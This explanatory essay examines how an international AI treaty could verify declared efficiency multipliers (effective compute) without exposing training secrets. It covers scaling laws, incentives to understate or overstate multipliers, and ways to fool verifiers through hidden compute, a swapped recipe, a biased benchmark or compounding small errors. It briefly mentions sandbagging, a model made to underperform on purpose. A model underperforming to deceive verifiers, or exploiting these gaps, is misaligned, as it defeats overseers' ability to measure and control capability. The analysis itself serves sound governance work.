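# Verifying declared algorithmic-efficiency multipliers without exposing proprietary training methods

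## What an efficiency multiplier is and why a treaty would need one

An efficiency multiplier measures how much less computation an AI developer needs to train a model than a fixed, published method would need to train an equally good one. A company that needs only a tenth as much has a multiplier of 10. An international agreement on how powerful AI systems may become could limit training computation, which governments can count, but developers could train more powerful models within the same limit as their methods improved. Multiplying each developer's computation by its efficiency multiplier would correct for this. However, the multiplier depends on methods that companies and states keep secret, so a party could cheat simply by misreporting it.

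### Compute, recipes and performance

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. During training, a computer feeds data to the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. This takes arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Physical compute, *C*, is the number of these operations that a developer actually executes to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy roughly 53,000 of these chips for ten weeks. It would take longer in practice, because chips in real use fall short of their rated speed.

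Sources differ on which training computation to count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data (pre-training) and then refine it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent to the total. A recital of the European Union's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The 1 per cent figure dates from before post-training for reasoning became a main focus of the leading laboratories, so the choice of what to count now matters more.

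Training with more compute improves models fairly predictably. When researchers train the same kind of model at a range of sizes and plot the loss (the model's error when it predicts data it has not seen) against compute, they get a smooth curve called a scaling law. Scores on tests of ability, such as coding problems or science questions, also rise with compute, though less smoothly.

The curve depends on the training recipe. A recipe is the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the data preparation and the post-training steps that a developer uses to make a model.

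### The distance between two curves

To turn that movement into a number, a treaty would have to name one published recipe as the reference recipe, with a multiplier of 1 by definition. The reference curve shows the performance this recipe reaches at each amount of physical compute. A better recipe's curve lies to the left of the reference curve because it reaches the same performance with less compute.

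The multiplier is the size of that shift. Take a model that a developer trained with *C* operations, and measure its performance, *p*. Find the point on the reference curve where the reference recipe reaches *p*, and read off how much compute it needs to get there; call that amount *R*(*p*). Then

*m* = *R*(*p*) / *C*

and effective compute is

*m* × *C* = *R*(*p*).

As the second line shows, effective compute is the amount of physical compute the public recipe would have needed to produce an equally good model. In principle, then, a verifier (the party that checks a declaration, whether a rival state, an international body or a trusted third party) could calculate it from *p* and the reference curve alone, without knowing *C*. But a developer can make *p* look worse than it is by having the model underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

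If post-training does not count towards *C* but *p* is measured on the finished model, *m* will include whatever post-training adds. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements are worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. *m* also includes gains from better data. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in data.

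A single number fully describes a recipe only if the recipe's curve runs parallel to the reference curve, and parallel curves are an oversimplification, according to the same post. Some improvements bring larger gains as developers use more compute, so a recipe might have a multiplier of 5 in a small experiment and 20 in a full-sized run.

### What a physical cap misses

Training methods improve so quickly that a cap on operations alone would not stop effective compute from growing, though it would be far easier to police. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, roughly estimated that the effective compute of frontier training had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. More physical compute accounted for a factor of 4.2, better algorithms for 2.8 and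 post-training for 3, the last being an informal guess. A physical cap would stop only the first kind of growth. The other two factors multiply to 8.4 a year, so after two years at those rates a developer exactly at the cap would have some 70 times the effective compute it started with.

The exact figures are too uncertain to rely on. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in pre-training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The Epoch AI newsletter post that collects them gives a personal best guess of about 10-fold for all of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Even at the bottom of that interval, the effective compute permitted under a fixed cap on physical compute would double every year.

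A physical cap also treats rivals unequally. If two states each use 10²⁶ operations, one with a multiplier of 20 and the other with a multiplier of 4, the first can train a model with five times as much effective compute. Under a cap of 10²⁷ effective FLOP, the first state could run 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the second 2.5 × 10²⁶, and their models would be comparable. A more efficient training method would still save its owner money, but it would no longer produce a stronger model, which is much of this cap's appeal to whoever is behind. Negotiators could instead cap physical compute and lower the cap on a schedule, but that would treat every developer as equally efficient.

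The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses weighted units of this kind. A country's consumption under the Protocol is the tonnage of each substance multiplied by its ozone depletion potential, the damage a given mass of the substance does relative to the same mass of CFC-11, a once common refrigerant. CFC-11 has the value 1 and the fire-extinguishing agent halon-1301 has the value 10, so a tonne of halon-1301 counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11. Effective compute is calculated in the same way, with the reference recipe in place of CFC-11.

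An efficiency multiplier is harder to determine than an ozone depletion potential, which is a property of a molecule. Any competent laboratory can obtain the substance and study how it breaks down, and a tonne of it does the same harm whoever releases it. The multiplier depends on a training method that its developer keeps private. Two companies could run the same 10²⁶ operations on identical chips and have multipliers of 2 and 20, and an outsider who watched the chips would see no difference. Developers do not plan to publish the difference either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises public reports on the risks of the company's models, but reserves the right to redact "technical details of our models and training methodologies".

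### An example, and who gains from misstating

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁷ effective FLOP. A developer spends 10²⁶ physical FLOP on a run with a recipe whose true multiplier is 20. The declared multiplier, the figure the developer or its state reports under the agreement, is 8.

| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Efficiency multiplier | 20 | 8 |
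| Effective compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of the cap | 200% | 80% |

The run's effective compute is twice the legal limit, but the declared multiplier of 8 makes it appear to be at 80% of the limit. Inspectors could count every chip in the building and check the electricity bills without finding a discrepancy, because the reported physical compute is accurate. Any declared multiplier below 10 would have put the run under the limit, and 8 leaves some margin if inspectors question the figure.

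A cap therefore gives developers a reason to understate their multipliers. The number of operations a developer may run is the cap divided by its declared multiplier, so under a cap of 10²⁷, declaring 8 instead of 20 raises the limit from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. This benefits the developer as much as permission to use 2.5 times as many chips, and an understated multiplier is much easier to hide than a data centre.

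A state could have the opposite incentive, to overstate its multiplier, in the year a treaty uses as its baseline. Treaties often set allowances as a share of what each party did in a baseline year; the Montreal Protocol tied the CFC allowances of industrialised countries to their consumption in 1986. Suppose an AI treaty lets each state keep half of its baseline effective compute. A state that ran 10²⁶ operations at a true multiplier of 20 is entitled to 10²⁷ effective FLOP. If it declares 40, it permanently gets 2 × 10²⁷. After the baseline year it would benefit from understating its multiplier again, but a sudden fall would be suspicious because training recipes tend to improve. It can instead keep declaring 40 every year while the true figure rises above 40.

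A company that is raising money also has a reason to claim a high multiplier, because it wants investors to believe that it gets more from each chip than its competitors do. It might therefore tell investors that its multiplier is 20 and tell the verifier that it is 8. A verifier who reads the financial press could ask about the gap, but the gap would not prove that the company had lied. A recipe can be 20 times as efficient as the reference recipe at writing code and 8 times as efficient at predicting ordinary text, so the company can choose which true figure to give each audience.

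Even an honest developer has a reason to dislike declaring these figures and having them verified, because anyone who knows a model's effective compute and physical compute can divide the first by the second and learn how far ahead the developer is in algorithmic efficiency.

### Where the unit has been in use

Effective compute began as a tool for companies' internal use. Their record with it is instructive because a company checking itself can see its own training recipe, so secrecy is not an obstacle.

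Anthropic used Effective Compute as a trigger for safety testing in version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025. The company would first make a preliminary check of a new model, then run comprehensive tests if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. One of the two ways to count as notably more capable was a rise of 4 times or more in Effective Compute on automated tests in risky domains. Anthropic defined an increase of *K* as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on the relevant tasks "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". Anthropic would also pause training if a model still in pre-training reached the Effective Compute of an existing model that required stronger security, and that security was not yet in place.

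This is close to the definition a treaty would need, but Anthropic's baseline was an earlier model of its own, and a treaty would need a public recipe that all parties can run. Anthropic also planned to measure performance on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, and would choose the weights itself. It left fine-tuning, better prompting and similar improvements out of the measure. It had no metric for those, so it counted them in calendar time, and six months' worth was the other trigger for full testing. Anthropic called measuring Effective Compute an open research question and warned that it might switch to another metric.

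The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin, a "6x scaling buffer", between the models it tested and a dangerous level of capability. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Staff relied instead on observation and rough estimates. Predicting danger at a larger scale is harder than comparing two training recipes, so the failure does not carry over directly to a treaty multiplier, but it occurred even though the staff had full access to the model, the code and the data.

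Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force from July 2026, no longer contains the 4-times trigger and mentions "Effective Compute" only in its log of past changes. The closest equivalent to the old trigger is the company's judgement that a model it is about to release is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic still uses the arithmetic in a footnote about the pace of progress, where it multiplies a 3-fold increase in compute by a 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a 9-fold "effective scaleup", and treats 81-fold in the same period as double the rate.

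OpenAI (2023) used a similar trigger in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for catastrophic risks. It would run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI's later announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs", which any trigger tied to the scale of training could miss.

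### Heim and Koessler's verdict

Heim and Koessler wrote the most direct assessment of the unit as a tool for regulators, comparing it with physical compute and several other metrics. They call it "highly promising" and imagine that a standard version, built on an agreed basket of benchmarks, might become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. For now, however, they recommend that regulators not use it.

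Some of their objections are about definition, since nobody has agreed on which measure of performance to use or at which point in a model's life to apply it. Loss is easy to measure and hard to fake but is a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Test scores are closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can game them. A developer can work out the physical compute of a run before it starts, but effective compute depends on how well the model turns out, so the parties to a treaty would learn for certain that a run had broken the cap only after the model existed. The remaining objections are about verification. To check the effective-compute figure, an outsider may need more proprietary information than a count of operations requires, and publishing that figure next to the physical one could expose a company's algorithmic progress and intensify the race between companies.

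Heim and Koessler's text describes effective compute as difficult to measure, easy to circumvent and difficult to verify, but their table comparing all the metrics is less harsh. It rates effective compute "medium" on all three counts, below the "high" for physical compute, and "medium to high" on tracking risk, where physical compute gets only "medium". They were also looking for a first filter, an inexpensive way for a regulator to identify which models deserve a closer look. Such a filter can be crude, but a cap can't be, because a party that gets around it gains an advantage over every party that complies.

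The laws that Heim and Koessler examined set compute thresholds as counts of operations, with no weighting for efficiency. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, a threshold the European Commission may adjust as algorithms improve. OpenAI notes that its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind, depends on "specific legal compute thresholds", but its Preparedness Framework does not.

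### Three claims in one number

A treaty that adopted the unit anyway would require its verifier to check how much compute the developer used, which recipe it used, and how much better that recipe is than the reference recipe. The developer in the example lied outright about the multiplier, but it could have reached the same 8 × 10²⁶ by cheating on any of the three.

It could admit to a multiplier of 20 but report only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, having done the rest of the run at an undeclared site. Of the three claims, outsiders are best placed to check the number of operations. Heim and Koessler point out that a company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without disclosing proprietary details.

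A developer could report its compute truthfully but show the verifier last year's recipe. If that recipe has a multiplier of 8, even an accurate measurement will return 8. The error is in assuming that the developer used that recipe to train the model.

It could instead hand over the right recipe but influence the comparison, by arguing for a test on which the recipe does poorly, or for a small-scale experiment if the recipe's advantage appears only in large runs.

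Because the claims multiply together, small deceptions compound. If a developer under-reported its compute by 21 per cent, showed an outdated recipe worth 21 per cent less than its real one, and biased the comparison down by another 21 per cent, a run at 2 × 10²⁷ would appear to be just under the cap. A verifier that accepted errors of that size on each check, a respectable standard for any one of them, would pass a run at twice the legal limit.

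## Why the multiplier changes with the way it is measured

An honest developer would still have to choose among several correct figures for its multiplier. The formula *m* = *R*(*p*) / *C* does not specify which recipe produces the reference curve, which test measures the performance *p*, or which operations count toward *C*. Even if the parties agree on all three, the multiplier can change with the size of the training run.

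### Gains that grow with scale

The clearest evidence on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which compares two architectures, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced it, can relate each piece of a passage directly to the others. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The researchers tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each architecture, then compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

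The multiplier depended on the size of the run. In the paper's original figures, which Epoch AI quotes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revised version of the paper gives 7.9 and 29 at about the same sizes. In both versions, the multiplier roughly quadrupled within one set of small experiments, although neither recipe had improved.

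This happens because the two curves have different slopes. Once the researchers subtract 1.9, the error that they estimate no model could remove on this text, the Transformer's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 and the LSTM's to the power −0.067. On a graph with logarithmic axes both are straight lines, and the Transformer's is steeper. In general, if the reference recipe's loss falls with exponent *a* and the developer's with exponent *b*, setting the two losses equal gives

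*m*(*C*) = *k* × *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

where *k* is a constant. If *a* and *b* are equal, the lines are parallel, the power is zero, and *m* is simply *k* at every scale. With the measured exponents the power is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies *m* by about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues also took a modern Transformer and undid four refinements that the field had adopted since 2017. The older version's loss fell almost as steeply, so the two curves were nearly parallel, and the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. Testing the refinements one at a time had suggested a combined gain of 3.55 times. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the direct comparison gave 7.9. A developer that tests each improvement alone and multiplies the results could therefore declare far too high a figure in good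 faith.

Extending the lines to the size of real training runs produces large multipliers. According to Epoch AI, the original version's multiplier is above 20,000 at 10²³ operations. The revised version gives 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for training budgets in 2023. That multiplier is the product of a factor of 352 from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7 from a correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data, and 2.6 from everything else the researchers counted.

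These large figures are much less certain than the small ones. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations for Transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the extrapolation covers some five orders of magnitude. In the revised paper's sensitivity test, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction moves the estimate of 3,360 to anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The LSTM might also do better if researchers tuned it as thoroughly as they have tuned Transformers. The finding that the gain grows with scale is well supported within the measured range, but the gain's size at the frontier is a guess.

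The reference recipe determines how much of this growth appears in a declaration. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models built with the same recipe, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The multiplier rises by about 63 per cent a year when the reference is an LSTM, but stays at 2 when it is an ordinary Transformer. Under a treaty with an old reference recipe, a state that had invented nothing and only bought more chips would therefore appear to be making rapid efficiency progress.

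Even the constant 2 is open to dispute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, cites one study that puts the gain from a mixture of experts at 7-fold at 10²² operations and another at 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. Other gains shrink, and the same article cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps in small runs but that, with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. A multiplier measured in a small experiment can therefore be too low or too high for the full-sized run.

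Scale-dependence also weakens one argument for measuring effective compute. Using the original paper's figures, Forethought calculates that between 2017 and 2025 algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient at the compute levels developers reached, but only 155 times as efficient for a developer limited to 10¹⁸ operations. If later gains follow the same pattern, a cap on physical compute would also slow efficiency growth, so the loophole that effective compute is meant to close would be smaller than one would expect from historical rates. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for post-training, where most of the recent effort has gone.

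### Loss or test scores

Loss gives clean curves, but it compares models fairly only if they predict the same text, split into the same tokens. Developers train on different data, and a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han (2026) ran into this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, when they tried to separate the contribution of data from that of the model recipe. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

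Two of their results show how much the choice of measure matters. At 10¹⁹ operations, the NeoX recipe scored worse on the tests than the older GPT-2 recipe but had lower loss on text that was in neither one's training data. With GPT-2 as the reference, NeoX would have a multiplier below 1 by test score and above 1 by loss. Patel and Han suspect that the test scores are noisy, which would itself be a problem for a treaty. They also found that the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, seemed to do much worse than a plain set of web pages linked from Reddit. Their explanation is that the tests cover ordinary English prose, so much of the Pile's content did not help. A test of coding or law might have favoured the Pile.

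Leading companies' models differ in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many tests into a single capability score for each model and checked how well that score predicted the individual results. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a multimodal one, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the multimodal test. The paper treats this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. If they do, a basket with more coding would raise Anthropic's multiplier relative to Google's, even if neither company had changed its recipe.

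For some abilities, the reference recipe levels off below the performance of the developer's model. No amount of compute closes the gap, so the multiplier *R*(*p*) is undefined. For example, a text-only reference recipe will not learn to read an X-ray even with a thousand times more text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, describes several advances as impossible to express as efficiency, including the ability to handle images and training on human feedback.

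### Data, teachers and post-training

Better data raises the multiplier more than better algorithms do, at least in small models. Patel and Han found that data improvements between 2019 and 2025 were worth a factor of 12.0 at 10¹⁹ operations, and model improvements a factor of 3.7. This fits the general argument made earlier in Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. The 2019 data consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, the public collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained separate models to predict which pages would be useful. Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from such selection because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

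Multiplying the two factors gives 44, but comparing the 2025 recipe and data with the 2019 recipe and data gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Data preparation is part of a training recipe, so 15 looks like the right figure to declare. But a negotiator could reasonably want to isolate the training method by running the reference recipe on the developer's own data, which would give a figure close to 3.7.

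Some of the best training data comes from other models. A developer can have a strong model write or rewrite training text (synthetic data), or train a small model to imitate a large one's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3 per cent of the training compute. By the usual calculation, which leaves out the teacher's compute, DistilBERT's training method is about thirty times as efficient as BERT's. If BERT's training is included, the total is about 103 per cent of the compute used to train BERT alone, for a slightly worse model.

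The argument for counting the teacher's compute is that the student could not exist without it. If that compute were left out, a state could train one very large model before a treaty took effect and then use it to produce many small, apparently super-efficient ones. But a teacher is often a product in its own right and may have many students, so counting its full compute for each student would count the same operations repeatedly. The teacher may also belong to another company, which sells access to it and does not reveal how much compute it used. Epoch AI's newsletter adds that distillation lets a developer match an existing model cheaply but does not by itself produce a model better than the best so far. Distillation might therefore matter less for a treaty concerned only with the frontier than for one also meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

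Post-training is even harder to capture in a single multiplier. In Epoch AI's table of estimates, the first reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer, improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly 10 times more training compute. Part of that gain comes from the extra computation used to answer each question. A tester who lets a model run for an hour will therefore measure a higher multiplier than one who cuts the same model off after a minute.

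Since effective compute equals *R*(*p*), the rule for counting *C* matters only when different people check *C* and the multiplier. Suppose inspectors count only pre-training and find 10²⁶ operations, while a separate experiment on models without post-training gives a multiplier of 6. The product is 6 × 10²⁶, which is under a cap of 10²⁷. If reasoning training adds the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute, the model the developer actually uses has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap.

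Counting chip time instead of operations causes a similar mismatch. According to the same forum essay, FlashAttention, which arranges part of the Transformer's arithmetic to suit the chip, made some training setups about three times as fast. It did not change the number of operations, so an inspector who infers *C* from chip hours would need a different multiplier from one who reads *C* off an operation counter.

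### The pace of the whole field

Published estimates of how fast the whole field is improving differ too much for a verifier to use them to catch an implausible declaration. They differ partly because they measure different things.

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the result, the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell a little under 3-fold a year.

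*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used test scores to estimate a yearly gain of about 6-fold. It treats a model's capability as *k* × log(compute) + *b*, where *b* is the quality of the recipe and *k* (not the constant in the earlier formula) is how much capability rises with extra compute. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b* / *k*). Because *k* is in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the result. The researchers could estimate it from only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family gave a *k* of 0.20, which implies a 4-fold yearly gain, and another gave 0.12, which implies 20-fold. They left out distilled models and, lacking data, assumed that the gain is the same at every scale.

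The highest of the prominent estimates measures how quickly developers catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability among models released from 2023 to 2025. The yearly improvement was 16-fold by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. Both figures include post-training and any gains followers make by distilling the leaders' models, so they are a poor measure of how fast the leaders' own methods are improving.

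Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that the result came mainly from a few inefficiently trained models. If a company reaches some capability level with a very inefficient run, as many people believe xAI did with Grok 3, the next company to reach that level will appear to have made a large efficiency gain. The post's author reran the numbers without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The lower figure stayed at 16-fold and the higher one fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim that these models were the main cause. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the tests, but he agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up.

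| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, retrained at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of published language models, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Test scores of frontier models, without distilled ones | 6-fold (4 to 20 by model family) |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | All of training | about 10-fold |
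| MIRI | Least compute used to reach each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

Two estimates can agree by coincidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares the 2024 training figure with a 3.22-fold annual reduction in the cost of running models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, and concludes that the two measurements agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers the agreement between similar numbers a coincidence. It attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation, and most of the apparent gain in training to the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. The same confusion appears in documents written for policymakers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3-fold to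 60-fold.

Parker Whitfill criticizes estimates such as the one from 2024 for assuming that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, a criticism that bears directly on a treaty. Laboratories' software plainly differs, and if, for instance, those with the most compute also have the best training methods, the analysis will confuse the effects of the two. The true rate could be as much as 9 times slower than the 2024 figure, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The newsletter's author, who worked on the 2024 study, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

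It is hard to tell from outside how much laboratories differ. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, points out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two model families from 2023 on one test with about a tenth of the compute. The comment's author says an AI model wrote most of it. A reply suggested that Gopher had simply been trained on far more books. DeepMind would have a high multiplier whether the advantage came from the books or from another difference between the laboratories, and neither could be inferred from the model's date.

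The field's average pace can't be used to check the declaration of the developer in the running example, who declared a multiplier of 8 when the true one is 20. Three years after a reference recipe is published, the typical multiplier would be about 4 if efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, 27 if it grew 3-fold, and 1,000 if it grew 10-fold.

### Conventions a treaty would have to fix

The parties would have to define the reference recipe far more precisely than "a Transformer", by specifying a code release, a body of text, and rules for choosing the model size and learning rate at each amount of compute. A badly tuned reference inflates everyone's multiplier. When Gundlach and colleagues followed the published advice on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. A recent recipe would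 make a better reference than an old one, since developers' curves should be closer to its curve and more nearly parallel to it. But it would become outdated, and replacing it would change every multiplier on record.

The metric needs the same precision: which tests, with what weights, and how long a model may think before it answers.

The natural rule for scale is to declare the multiplier at the size of the actual run. In the running example, this means finding where the reference recipe would match a model with 2 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP, a scale larger than any run of a public recipe so far. A developer could instead declare a curve, giving the multiplier at several smaller sizes and the exponent that connects them. A curve contains more information than a single number but reveals more about the recipe.

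The treaty would have to say whether the multiplier describes the model after pre-training or the finished product, and apply the same choice to *C*. For distillation, it could count the teacher model's compute in full, divide it among the student models, or ignore it. Ignoring it is the simplest option and the one that most favors states that already own a large model.

These choices can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a developer runs 10²⁶ operations under a cap of 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and its recipe improves on the reference by as much as Patel and Han measured between 2019 and 2025. If the treaty requires the reference recipe to be run on the developer's own data, the multiplier is 3.7 and the model counts as 3.7 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, or 37 per cent of the cap. If the reference recipe is run on its own 2019 data, the multiplier is about 15 and the same model counts as 1.5 ×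 10²⁷, 50 per cent over the cap. These multipliers come from runs of 10¹⁹ operations and would differ at 10²⁶. Both rules are defensible. The first compares training methods, and the second compares what developers can build with everything they have. A state whose companies are strong in data would argue for the first, because it leaves the benefit of better data out of the multiplier.

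## Estimating the multiplier from the finished model

A verifier could estimate a developer's multiplier by testing the finished model to find *p*, reading *R*(*p*) off the reference curve and dividing by *C*. The developer would have to let the verifier query the model and provide evidence of how many operations the training run took, but could keep its code, data and methods private.

In the running example, the developer ran 10²⁶ operations and declared a multiplier of 8. If the verifier finds that the reference recipe would need 2 × 10²⁷ operations to produce an equally good model, the multiplier is 20 and the declaration is false. Performance improves so slowly with compute at this scale that the verifier has to measure it very precisely to tell a multiplier of 20 from one of 8.

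### How small errors in performance grow

Suppose the verifier measures performance by loss. The part of the loss above the floor that no model can get below is called the reducible loss. If the reference curve is a power law, the reference recipe's reducible loss after *C* operations is

ℓ = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

where *A* and *a* are constants that the verifier fits to a series of reference models. For a developer's model with reducible loss ℓ, solving for the compute that the reference recipe would need gives

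*R* = (*A*/ℓ)^(1/*a*)

and the multiplier is

*m* = (*A*/ℓ)^(1/*a*) / *C*

where *C* is now the developer's own physical compute.

The exponent 1/*a* makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in the reported reducible loss. If *a* is 0.05, a value assumed for illustration, 1/*a* is 20. A reported loss that is 1 per cent too high then makes the estimated multiplier too low by a factor of 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22. If the loss is 4.7 per cent too high, the factor is 2.5, and a multiplier of 20 is estimated as 8. An error of 3.5 per cent would be enough to bring the run under the cap.

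A given error changes the estimated multiplier less when the reference curve is steeper. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their small Transformers, and with that value it takes an error of 8.9 per cent to make a multiplier of 20 look like 8.

| Reported reducible loss too high by | Apparent multiplier, *a* = 0.05 | Apparent multiplier, *a* = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
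| 1% | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| 2% | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| 4.7% | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| 8.9% | 3.6 | 8.0 |

These percentages apply only to the reducible part of the loss, so the differences in total loss are smaller. If the floor is 1.9, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for their text, a model with a total loss of 2.1 has a reducible loss of 0.2. An error of 4.7 per cent in the reducible loss is about 0.009, or less than half a per cent of the total. The choice of test documents could easily shift the loss by that much. The verifier can avoid this error by running the reference models on the same text, but it still has to trust the loss it gets from the developer's model.

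The sensitivity comes from the scaling law. At *a* = 0.05, a developer must use 2.5 times as much compute to lower its reducible loss by about 4.5 per cent. A developer that cheats can therefore gain as much from a measurement error of that size as from having 2.5 times as many chips.

### Counting the operations

Errors in physical compute, *C*, do not grow in this way. If the verifier's figure for *C* is twice the true one, the estimated multiplier is half its true value. But the available checks on *C* are loose.

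*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes two ways to count training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

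Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, this cluster would take about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations the model required. At 20 per cent it would take 134 days, and at 60 per cent 45 days. A verifier who knew only the number of chips and the dates could therefore estimate *C* only to within a factor of three, and could not estimate the multiplier any more precisely.

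The parameter-based count uses the design of the model instead:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters active at each step and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model trains on. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating distant parts of a text to each other, but the error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

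To use the parameter-based count, the verifier must know the sizes of the model and its training set, which many developers keep secret. The hardware-based count reveals less, which is partly why the JRC report prefers it for regulation. The report also recommends that regulators ask for both counts and compare them. The two usually agree to within a factor of two, and the report would treat a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules.

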